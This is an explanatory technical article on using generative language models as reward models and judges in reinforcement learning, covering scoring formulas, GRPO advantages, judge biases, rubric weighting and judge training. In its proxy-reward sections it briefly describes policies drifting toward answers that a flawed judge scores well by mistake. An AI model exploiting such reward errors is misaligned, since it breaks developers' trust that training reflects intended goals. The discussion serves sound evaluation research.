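# Using a generative model as a reward model: how the reward is built, checked, and kept to its purpose

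## What does it mean to use a generative model as a reward model?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model does something and receives a numerical rating, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In a video game, the rating is the score. A chatbot's answer or a robot's attempt to fold a shirt comes with no score, so developers have to create one. A reward model is a model that produces this score.

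For years the usual reward model was a network that took in text and returned a single number. Developers now also get this number from generative models, which produce text, images or actions. A language model can write a verdict on an answer or estimate the probability that it is correct. It can also produce example answers, labels or checking programs that a developer uses to compute a reward. In both cases, one model's errors affect the training of another, and much of the work in this field is finding those errors.

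### The training loop

The model in training is called the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next actions in a given situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation in these terms. The situation is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Starting from "The color of the sky", a policy might add "is" and then "blue". The effect of each action is known, since the new token is simply added to the end of the text. The reward is not, because nothing in the finished sentence marks it as a win or a loss, so developers have to construct the reward from data.

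One round of training goes like this. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters. The adjustment, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it, is a product of two terms:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\theta$ the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to that answer. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. The advantage, $A$, is how much better the answer scored than expected. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative. Anything the developer cares about but leaves out of the score has no effect on $A$.

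*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed this division of labour as a research programme, in which the system learns what to achieve from people's feedback and finds out how through reinforcement learning. The paper assumed that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing the right behaviour. Generative reward models rely on the same assumption. The paper noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because they are about as hard to grade as to answer. Leike and colleagues thought grading is again easier than answering when the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to write.

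### Reward and return

A reward is the number for one step, or for one finished output. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

Lambert's example is CartPole, a textbook exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy earns 1 on every step while the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays on its track. A policy that manages 200 steps has a return of 200. Another that drops the pole after 15 steps has a return of 15, although each of those 15 steps earned exactly the same reward as the steps of the better policy. The reward for a single step can't tell the two apart. A push that looks harmless now may tip the pole ten steps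 later, and only the sum registers the difference. Walking robots pose the same problem. (Some robot tasks do give a reward only on success; Sun and van der Schaar put goal-reaching manipulation in that group.)

Developers usually score a chatbot's answer once, when it is complete. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) expresses this as a reward of zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the entire answer. The return is the sum of these rewards, so it equals that score. This is convenient, but every token shares the same score, so a high score for a good answer that contains one false sentence makes that sentence more likely too. Some reward models therefore score each step of a chain of reasoning, which makes the return a sum over steps again.

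How accurate a reward needs to be depends on whether the model scores a finished answer or each step. If it overrates a finished answer by 0.01, the return is 0.01 too high. If it scores a robot from video frames and overrates a motionless one by 0.01 per step, the return for an undiscounted episode of 500 steps is 5 too high.

### Scalar reward models and their limits

A scalar reward model outputs a single score without writing any text. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs one number. They train it on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one.

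The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices. If answers $a$ and $b$ have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 means little without another score to compare it with.

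OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made this method standard. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and trained on about 33,000 prompts. Policy training then used its score as the reward. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons. However, the reward model learned from the rankings of contractors who agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

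Pan and colleagues list the criticisms that scalar models have since drawn. The single number comes with no explanation, so nobody can see which criterion an answer failed. Replacing the final layer gives the network a different task from the one it was first trained on, which can distort what it has learned and make it less reliable on unfamiliar text. Models that score reasoning steps one at a time may give high marks to later steps that build on an early mistake. Scalar models also don't use the network's ability to work through an answer in words.

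Rule-based checkers avoid some of this. A unit test or a known solution settles whether a program or a sum is right. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such checkers need an accessible correct answer, which many tasks lack. Language models are also cheaper than human judges. By Lambert's figures for 2026, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one judgement from a strong language model costs less than a cent.

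The evidence is mixed on whether generative reward models are also more accurate, despite their popularity. Lambert writes that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Liu and colleagues find that they typically beat scalar reward models in some reasoning tasks when both start from the same base model, particularly at picking the best of several answers. Both claims can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Generative reward models are also usually slower because they have to write text before they give a score.

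### Scoring an answer against its neighbours

The update needs an advantage, and an advantage needs some idea of what score to expect. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the critic. That is a large saving, since the critic is typically as big as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. The policy instead writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group average in units of the group's standard deviation:

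$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take eight answers, with a reward of 1 for each that the reward model accepts and 0 for each that it rejects.

| Accepted | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
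| 6 of 8 | 0.750 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

An accepted answer gets a reward of 1 in both rows, but its advantage is more than four times as large when it is the only one accepted as when it is one of many. If the reward model accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles this case by collecting samples with non-zero advantages until there are enough for an update.

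Part of the imbalance comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. A lopsided group has a small standard deviation, so the division inflates the result, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes of a seven-to-one split. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight that GRPO puts on a small improvement at success rate $p$, which for large groups is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is about 3 when one answer in eight succeeds and 2 when half do. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Lambert is wary of treating this purely as a fix, because the policy may have most to learn from a hard problem that it solves only once in many attempts.

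When the reward comes from a generative model, the one accepted answer may be a false positive, meaning a bad answer that the model credited. That bad answer then gets the advantage of 2.65. The formula also removes the scale of the differences between scores. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but seven score 0.80 and one scores 0.81 because the model gives slightly more credit for its longer wording. That answer's advantage is also 2.65, the same as for the only correct answer among eight. Subtracting the mean does cancel a bias that shifts all eight scores equally.

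Most such training also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. Among other things, the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains.

### Three places to find a reward in a generative model

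Suppose the task is to answer short medical questions, and a user says they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether they can use ibuprofen for a headache. The policy replies that taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about paracetamol.

The most direct source of reward is a written verdict. A second language model, the judge, receives the question, the reply and some instructions, and writes an assessment. The instructions may include a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. One prompt that Lambert reproduces, for generating science rubrics, asks for 7 to 20 criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and small negative weights for common pitfalls. Here the rubric might give 5 points for naming the bleeding risk and 3 for sending the user to a professional, and take off 2 for recommending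 a dose of ibuprofen anyway. The reply earns all 8 points, and a program turns the marks into a reward by one of several formulas. When the only question is whether the reply is correct, the judge is acting as a verifier. (A program that checks answers is a verifier too.)

A developer can also base the reward on the model's probabilities instead of having it write an evaluation. The model receives the question and the reply, followed by "Is this answer correct?" It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of "Yes", say 0.93, is the reward. Alternatively, the developer can take a reference answer from a physician and measure the probability the model assigns to it after reading the policy's reasoning. Pan and colleagues divide generative reward models into critique-based and probability-based ones, though the two overlap because some models write out their reasoning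 before the developer reads off the probability of "Yes".

The remaining source is material that the generative model produces and the developer turns into a reward by some further step. This material takes several forms:

- Behaviour. The model writes a few thousand good replies to medical questions, and the developer fits a reward function under which those replies score well. Inferring a reward from examples of good conduct is known as inverse reinforcement learning.
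- Labels. The model compares pairs of replies, and its choices take the place of human ones in training a scalar reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in this kind of training, works this way. A language model picks the better of two answers in the light of written principles.
- Code. The model writes a short program that adds a point if the reply mentions bleeding and subtracts one if it contains a dose. For a robot, the program might read joint angles and speeds.

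With all of these, the generative model can produce all its output before the policy starts to train, so scoring takes little compute, but a mistake in the labels or the program stays there until someone looks for it.

### The reward as a proxy

The developer wants people on warfarin to get safe advice they can follow. The rubric measures whether a text satisfies a list, and the probability measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes". The program measures even less, since it would give the point to the dangerous sentence "Ibuprofen does not cause bleeding in people on warfarin". Each of these numbers is a proxy reward, a quantity that training uses in place of the intended goal. Proxy rewards caused problems before language models too. Leike and colleagues cited BLEU, an automatic score for translations, as a poor stand-in for quality that produces degenerate results when a system optimises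 it directly.

Human ratings are proxies as well. The contractors who rank answers are not the users who will rely on them, and they disagree with one another. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while data from AI models have little noise but more bias. Bias is worse for training because random errors tend to average out over thousands of answers. If a judge consistently prefers confident wording, each policy update pushes the model toward it.

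So a developer has to show that the reward is valid, even if the judge looks plausible. The basic method is to compare the reward with a gold standard, a more trusted measure that isn't used in training. For the medical task, physicians could grade a few hundred replies, and the developer could then count how many bad replies the judge accepted and how many good ones it rejected.

The result of such a test holds only for the replies tested. Pan and colleagues stress that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model trains on only a tiny fraction of them, and that a policy in training moves steadily further from the texts the reward model was trained on. The physicians' check covers the replies that the policy wrote at the time. Further training changes the replies and favours whichever ones score well, including those that score well by mistake.

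## How does a written judgement become a number?

A judge produces words, or probabilities over words, but the policy update needs one number per answer. The conversion method affects the trained model. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with seven rewards, each converted from the same judge's output in a different way. A separate preference model then compared each trained generator's images with the original generator's. It preferred the trained generator's images on 55% of prompts with the worst conversion and 66% with the best.

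### The probability of "Yes"

The simplest conversion is the probability of "Yes" from the warfarin example. With $x$ and $y$ again standing for the prompt and the answer, and $I$ for the question put to the judge, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

A judge model's verdict can be turned into a reward by using the probability the model gives to "Yes". This method goes back to *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), first posted in August 2024. Some of the probability usually falls on words other than "Yes" and "No", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.62 and "No" has 0.18, the reward is 0.62 / 0.80 = 0.775.

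A developer could also let the judge write its verdict and give a reward of 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", but this discards most of the information in the judge's probabilities. If the judge writes its more likely word, answers with "Yes" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both earn 1, so GRPO treats them the same.

The judge in *Generative Verifiers* is a language model fine-tuned on solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Its training minimises

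$$L = L_{\text{verify}} + \lambda L_{\text{solve}}$$

The first term is small when the model gives high probability to the right verdict, and the second is small when it gives high probability to known correct solutions. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. Training the model to solve problems made it a better verifier, but too much of this training made it worse at verifying.

The paper compared this judge with a scalar verifier. The judge did about as well or slightly better when it gave its verdict immediately, and much better when it reasoned first.

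### Reasoning before the verdict

In this version the judge writes a critique $v$ that checks the solution step by step, and only then answers the yes-or-no question. A single critique may contain a mistake, so the developer samples $K$ of them and averages:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k, I)$$

Suppose four critiques lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.90. The reward is their average, 0.70. The paper calls this method majority voting, although it doesn't count votes.

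In one of its examples, the critique helps the verifier reject a wrong solution. Two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution puts the price of the pair at $8 instead of the correct $16. The scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999, and the generative verifier scored it 0.0015.

The main test was best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions and the verifier picks one. With 32 solutions per problem, accuracy on two word-manipulation tasks rose from 5% to 45.3%. With 16 solutions, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 73% to 93.4%. Verifiers trained only on GSM8K also raised accuracy on the harder MATH benchmark from 28% to 44.6%.

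The lower figure in each pair appears to be the generator's accuracy with a single attempt, so the gain includes the benefit of having more attempts to choose from. A more direct comparison is between the two verifiers. On MATH, the generative verifier needed five solutions to match the scalar verifier's result with 32, or 6.4 times fewer. But at the default of 32 critiques per solution, those five would need 160 written critiques, while the scalar verifier needed 32 short passes.

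The experiments also used the verifier only to choose among finished solutions, and the paper left training a policy on its scores to future work. Later judges such as DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). *TOPReward* (2026) applies the single-word reading to robots, using the model's probability of "True" after a video of the attempt as the reward.

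### A score read as an average

"Yes" and "No" suit questions of correctness. For quality, developers more often ask for a score, say from 0 to 9. The judge assigns a probability to each digit, and the reward is the expected score:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{s=0}^{9} s \cdot p(s \mid x, y)$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the reward is the expected score, 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. A second answer with probabilities of 0.5 for 7, 0.3 for 6 and 0.2 for 5 has an expected score of 6.3. The most likely written score is 7 for both answers, even though the judge's probabilities favour the first.

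A language model writes a score such as "7.7" as several tokens, so the probability of the first digit reflects only part of its assessment. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, therefore have the judge write a whole number rather than a decimal, and compute the expected score from the token probabilities. They include only the tokens for valid scores, which excludes any probability on punctuation or stray words.

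The average is usually the better choice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared it with the most likely judgement on four judge models from 2023 and 2024, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, the two answers had the same most likely score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the average picked the better answer about 70% of the time.

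Even with 99 possible scores, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution of scores usually works better than taking one score, but that the best range of scores varies with the judge and the dataset. A developer therefore has to test the scale on the task at hand.

### Win rates within a group

GRPO only uses differences between answers to the same prompt, so a developer can skip absolute scores and ask the judge which of two answers is better. With $G$ answers in the group, an answer that wins $W_i$ of its comparisons and ties $T_i$ gets

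$$r_i = \frac{W_i + \tfrac{1}{2}T_i}{G-1}$$

Suppose A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

Every comparison is worth exactly one point, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5. Four dangerous medical answers would get the same set of rewards as four excellent ones, and the least dangerous would get a 1. The average reward also can't be used to tell whether the policy is improving.

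Using win rates prevents a tiny difference in scores from producing a huge advantage, like the 2.65 that an extra 0.01 earned in the earlier example. With a full ranking of eight answers, the top answer's advantage is always 1.53. But the judge still ranks answers that are equally good, and any small bias it has decides their order.

Some judges are more accurate when they compare two answers, and others when they score each answer separately. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, when it compared answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 74.2% when it compared answers, but 79.3% with separate scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a stronger model can make good use of seeing both answers.

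### Rubrics

Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$ in a rubric, and let $m_j$ be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. A common formula divides the total by the most points an answer could earn and replaces negative results with zero:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

With the warfarin rubric's weights of 5, 3 and −2, the reply that earned all 8 points gets 8/8 = 1. A reply that names the bleeding risk but recommends a dose of ibuprofen gets (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375. A reply that only says "ask your pharmacist" gets 3/8, which is also 0.375. The policy would learn to treat these last two as equally good, although the ibuprofen reply could hurt someone and the pharmacist reply is only unhelpful, so the weights need as much testing as the criteria.

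The judge can also read the rubric and give one overall score. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with adding up scores for individual criteria while training a 7-billion-parameter model to write long research reports. The untrained model scored 32.1 on the paper's benchmark. After two passes through the data with GRPO, it still scored 32.1 when trained on one overall score per report, but reached 41.2 when trained on the summed criterion scores. With Dr. GRPO, both methods scored about 37.5.

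The strongest method that scored each report separately was GDPO, which normalises each part of the reward on its own before combining them. It reached 50.7, against 50.6 for win rates over all pairs. Separate scoring can therefore match pairwise comparison if the developer combines the criteria well. The combination matters partly because a criterion met by every answer in the group adds the same amount to each reward, so it cancels out and no longer helps to separate the answers. Yang and colleagues warn that this may happen first to easy or stylistic criteria.

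### What judging costs

The number of judge calls grows linearly with group size when the judge scores each answer separately, and quadratically when it compares every pair.

| Conversion | Calls for a group of $G$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers in one message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes" probability, expected score, or rubric in one call | $G$ | 8 | 16 |
| Ten-item rubric, one call per criterion | $10G$ | 80 | 160 |
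| "Yes" averaged over 32 critiques | $32G$ | 256 | 512 |
| All pairs, one order | $G(G-1)/2$ | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | $G(G-1)$ | 56 | 240 |
| Knockout tournament, run three times | $3(G-1)$ | 21 | 45 |

Showing a judge all the candidates in one message is the cheapest option in the table, but also one of the least reliable. When Chang and colleagues showed a judge eight images this way, shuffling them changed its top choice in 62.5% of groups. Adding a clearly worse image could also change which of the better ones won. To separate this effect from the judge's ordinary noise, they tested each set of candidates with fifty different worse images, then with fifty near-identical copies of a single worse image. For all five judges, the share of sets in which the winner varied with the added image was 22 to 31 percentage points higher with the different images than with the copies.

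A tournament uses fewer calls than comparing every pair of answers, but is less accurate. With eight answers, the model compares them in pairs and the winner of each pair advances, which takes seven calls in total. Each win earns a point, so the champion gets 3 points, the losing finalist 2 and the two losing semi-finalists 1 each. The other four get nothing, even if one of them was the second-best answer and was drawn against the best one in the first round. Repeating the tournament several times with a new draw each time reduces the effect of an unlucky draw.

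In the research-report experiment, three tournaments per prompt gave a score of 52.3 after the first pass through the data, against 46.3 for comparing all pairs. The best setting after the second pass reached 55.1. The evidence for tournaments is weaker than it looks, because these scores are the best of ten settings, each apparently trained once, and the results vary erratically with the number of tournaments. With one bracket design, two tournaments gave 50.0 after the first pass, three gave 42.6 and four gave 49.9. The same model also judged reports in training and graded them on the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect that model's particular preferences.

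The number of calls is only a rough guide to how long a method takes. Separate scoring took an average of 11.5 hours in that experiment, and comparing all pairs took 88.6. A single tournament took 59.7 hours, although it makes one call fewer than separate scoring. Each tournament call covers two long reports, and later rounds must wait for earlier ones, which may explain part of the difference.

For images, Chang and colleagues measured 43.6 seconds per training step with one message per group and 81.2 seconds with 56 messages. The one-message reward still performed worse after three times as many steps, which used 7.3 GPU-hours, compared with 4.5 for the 56-message reward.

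### Position bias and length bias

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. In the image experiments, the first image shown won 62.5% of comparisons. If a program always shows the lower-numbered image first, this bias gives lower-numbered images higher rewards. The first image in each group earned 0.625 on average and the last earned 0.376, although the numbering had nothing to do with quality.

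The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.80 of being better when A comes first, and 0.40 when A comes second. Counting votes produces a tie, one win each. Chang and colleagues instead add up the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} + \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} = 1.39 - 0.41 = 0.98$$

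The sum is positive, so A wins. If appearing first adds a fixed amount $b$ to a response's log-odds, A gains $b$ in one order and loses $b$ in the other, so the bias cancels in the sum.

Most of the benefit came from adding log-odds. Asking in both orders and counting votes raised the trained generator's win rate against the original from 62.6% to 63.2%, while adding log-odds instead raised it to 66.4%. Human raters saw less of a difference, choosing the log-odds version over the vote-counting one in 53.1% of comparisons, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Text judges show the same pattern in accuracy tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on a scale that allowed ties, Wang and colleagues found that combining the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner gave 73.1% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for picking a winner in each order first.

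Length bias is harder to remove than position bias because swapping the order of the answers doesn't cancel it. If a longer answer gets a bonus $\ell$ in its log-odds, it gets that bonus in both orders, so the sum of the two log-odds contains $2\ell$. Scoring answers one at a time removes position bias between them but not length bias. Subtracting the group average doesn't help either, unless all the answers are equally long.

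Zhang, Wang and colleagues give an example from chemistry in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026). One answer correctly picked the reaction of zinc with silver nitrate, while the other discussed every option in detail but picked a reaction that doesn't happen. An ordinary judge preferred the wrong answer. A judge told to consider many criteria also preferred it, and gave it credit for being comprehensive. A judge that first worked out the problem chose the correct answer.

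### When should a judge reason?

Written reasoning helped a lot in *Generative Verifiers*, but Wang and colleagues found that it often made judges less accurate. When they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, judges that answered immediately were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. A critique commits the judge to one line of argument, which concentrates the probabilities on one score. The spread of GPT-4o's scores fell by more than half. The two results are compatible because the verifiers in the earlier paper were trained to check maths and their scores were averaged over 32 critiques, while Wang and colleagues asked untrained judges for one brief explanation, mostly on questions of general quality.

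More recent models show a similar split between tasks. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran small Qwen3 models as judges with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most on maths and code, where a judge has to check steps. It helped little and sometimes hurt on safety and factual knowledge, because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

More reasoning improves some models' judgements but not others'. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro reason about four times as much. The model's agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84.0%, while the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. On a fixed budget, a smaller model that reasons more is often the better choice, as *OSWorld-Pro*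 (2026) found for GPT-5.6 models judging agents that operate a computer.

More reasoning doesn't fix every weakness. At its maximum reasoning setting, the best of those judges identified which subgoal an agent was pursuing almost as well as people did (97.0% against 98.4%), but it was much less accurate than people at judging whether the subgoal was feasible (61.9% against 91.6%).

Some systems therefore use written reasoning only in some cases. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* switches between a quick scalar score and written reasoning within one model. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples five quick answers and skips the reasoning if at least four agree. On MATH, 58% of problems met this test. The paper's text reports a 62% cut in waiting time, but its component-by-component results, 2.2 seconds against 3.4, imply about 35%. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4%. However,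 agreement shows only that the model is consistent, since five quick answers can share the same mistake.

The kind of reasoning also matters. *Beyond Length Scaling* compares breadth, where the judge covers many criteria, with depth, where it solves the problem itself and then uses its solution to judge a few criteria. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge after training on example critiques, and again after reinforcement learning on its verdicts.

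| Reasoning style | Preference, examples only | Correctness, examples only | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Both, by task | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

For the judge trained only on examples, breadth suits matters of preference and depth suits correctness, as the paper concludes. But after reinforcement learning, depth alone does as well as breadth on preference and much better on correctness, so depth is the better choice for a developer who wants a single style. A mixture is still slightly better. Length doesn't explain the results, since the breadth judge wrote the most, at 824 tokens per judgement against 702 for depth.

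### Judging with and without a reference answer

All these conversions work with or without a reference answer. If there is a reference, the judge only has to decide whether the response means the same thing; otherwise it has to recall or work out what is right.

Checking whether a response matches an expected answer is often easy. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B for this, and the model's decisions agreed with human ones in 99 of 100 randomly chosen cases. The questions had definite answers, and the paper used a model mainly because the responses expressed those answers in too many ways for a simple program to read.

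*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of judge to train a model on factual questions. A response earned 1 if GPT-4o judged that it matched the target answer, and 0 otherwise. Declining to answer and making up an answer both earned 0, so the reward did not favor admitting ignorance. The paper also warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers even when given the target answer.

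Reference solutions are useful in training even when the verifier won't have them later. In *Generative Verifiers*, the model that wrote the example critiques for grade-school maths could see a correct solution, but the verifier trained on those critiques could not. Giving the critique writer that solution raised best-of-16 accuracy from 87.8% to 91.7% for a 7-billion-parameter verifier. In the depth style, the judge writes its own reference solution during the judgement. If that solution is wrong, the judge may reject a correct answer for disagreeing with it, or accept an answer that makes the same mistake.

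## How is a generative judge trained, and how are its reasons checked?

A developer can prompt a language model to act as a judge, but training usually makes its verdicts more accurate. The training data may be written critiques, pairs of good and bad critiques, or labels that give the right verdict. Labels are the cheapest and most common, but they can't be used to detect when a judge picks the right answer for irrelevant or made-up reasons. Since late 2025, developers have increasingly trained judges on their reasons as well.

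### Imitating written critiques

The simplest method trains the judge to reproduce existing critiques. Each training example contains a question, its answers, a critique and a verdict, and training makes the judge more likely to write that critique and verdict. Experts can write the critiques, but their time is expensive, so developers often use a stronger language model instead.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, first trained their judges on explanations written by a model such as OpenAI's o3. They gave that model about 8,700 pairs of answers, told it which answer in each pair was better, and had it explain why. A model that already has the verdict can write a plausible defence of it without judging the answers.

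Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used two methods to collect training critiques for a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. In the first, the prompt included the right verdict, and some of the resulting critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. In the second, a model judged each set of answers three times without being given the verdict, and the developers discarded critiques that reached the wrong one. They also discarded questions that the model got right all three times, because these were too easy. The critiques written without the verdict were more useful. Leaving them out lowered the average benchmark score of the imitation-trained judge from 68.8 to 67.4, while leaving out the critiques written with the verdict lowered it to 68.0.

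Imitation can also make a judge worse. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 examples with human critiques, and its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. Training on the same data raised the average accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 63.1% to 65.2%.

### Comparing good critiques with bad ones

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lets a judge learn from bad critiques too. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of this method for judges. In a typical version, the judge writes several critiques of the same two answers, and the developer pairs a critique $v^+$ that reached the right verdict with a critique $v^-$ that reached the wrong one. Training then minimises

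$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(v^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(v^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability the judge now gives to a critique, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)$ is the probability it gave before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in probability counts. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the score replaced by the change in how likely the judge is to write the critique. With $\beta = 1$, a judge that has become twice as likely to write the good critique and half as likely to write the bad one has a loss of 0.22, down from 0.69 before training.

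The developer needs only answers with known verdicts, because the judge writes the critiques. But the developer usually collects the pairs before training, so the judge gets no feedback on new mistakes it begins to make during training.

### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning solves this by scoring new critiques throughout training. The judge is now the policy, and GRPO compares a group of its critiques of the same answers. In RM-R1, the reward depends only on the critique's verdict. It is 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

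This training needs only answers with known verdicts. RM-R1 used a cleaned part of a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs, plus 8,000 pairs about code and 10,000 about maths. It prompts the judge to classify the question first. If the question calls for reasoning, the judge solves it and then compares the two answers with its own solution. If the question is conversational, the judge writes a weighted rubric, justifies it and uses it to compare the answers.

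The best RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks, against 78.8 for the best scalar model in the comparison, which had 70 billion. The whole gain came from RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style. RM-R1 scored 83.9 on it, and the scalar model scored 70.9. The scalar model did better on the other two benchmarks, scoring 95.1 against 90.9 on RewardBench and 70.5 against 69.8 on RMB.

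J1 is another judge trained with reinforcement learning. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list scores of 85.7 on RewardBench and 73.4 on RM-Bench for its 8-billion-parameter version, and 85.2 and 70.2 for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. The two started from different base models, so the score differences are weak evidence of which training method is better.

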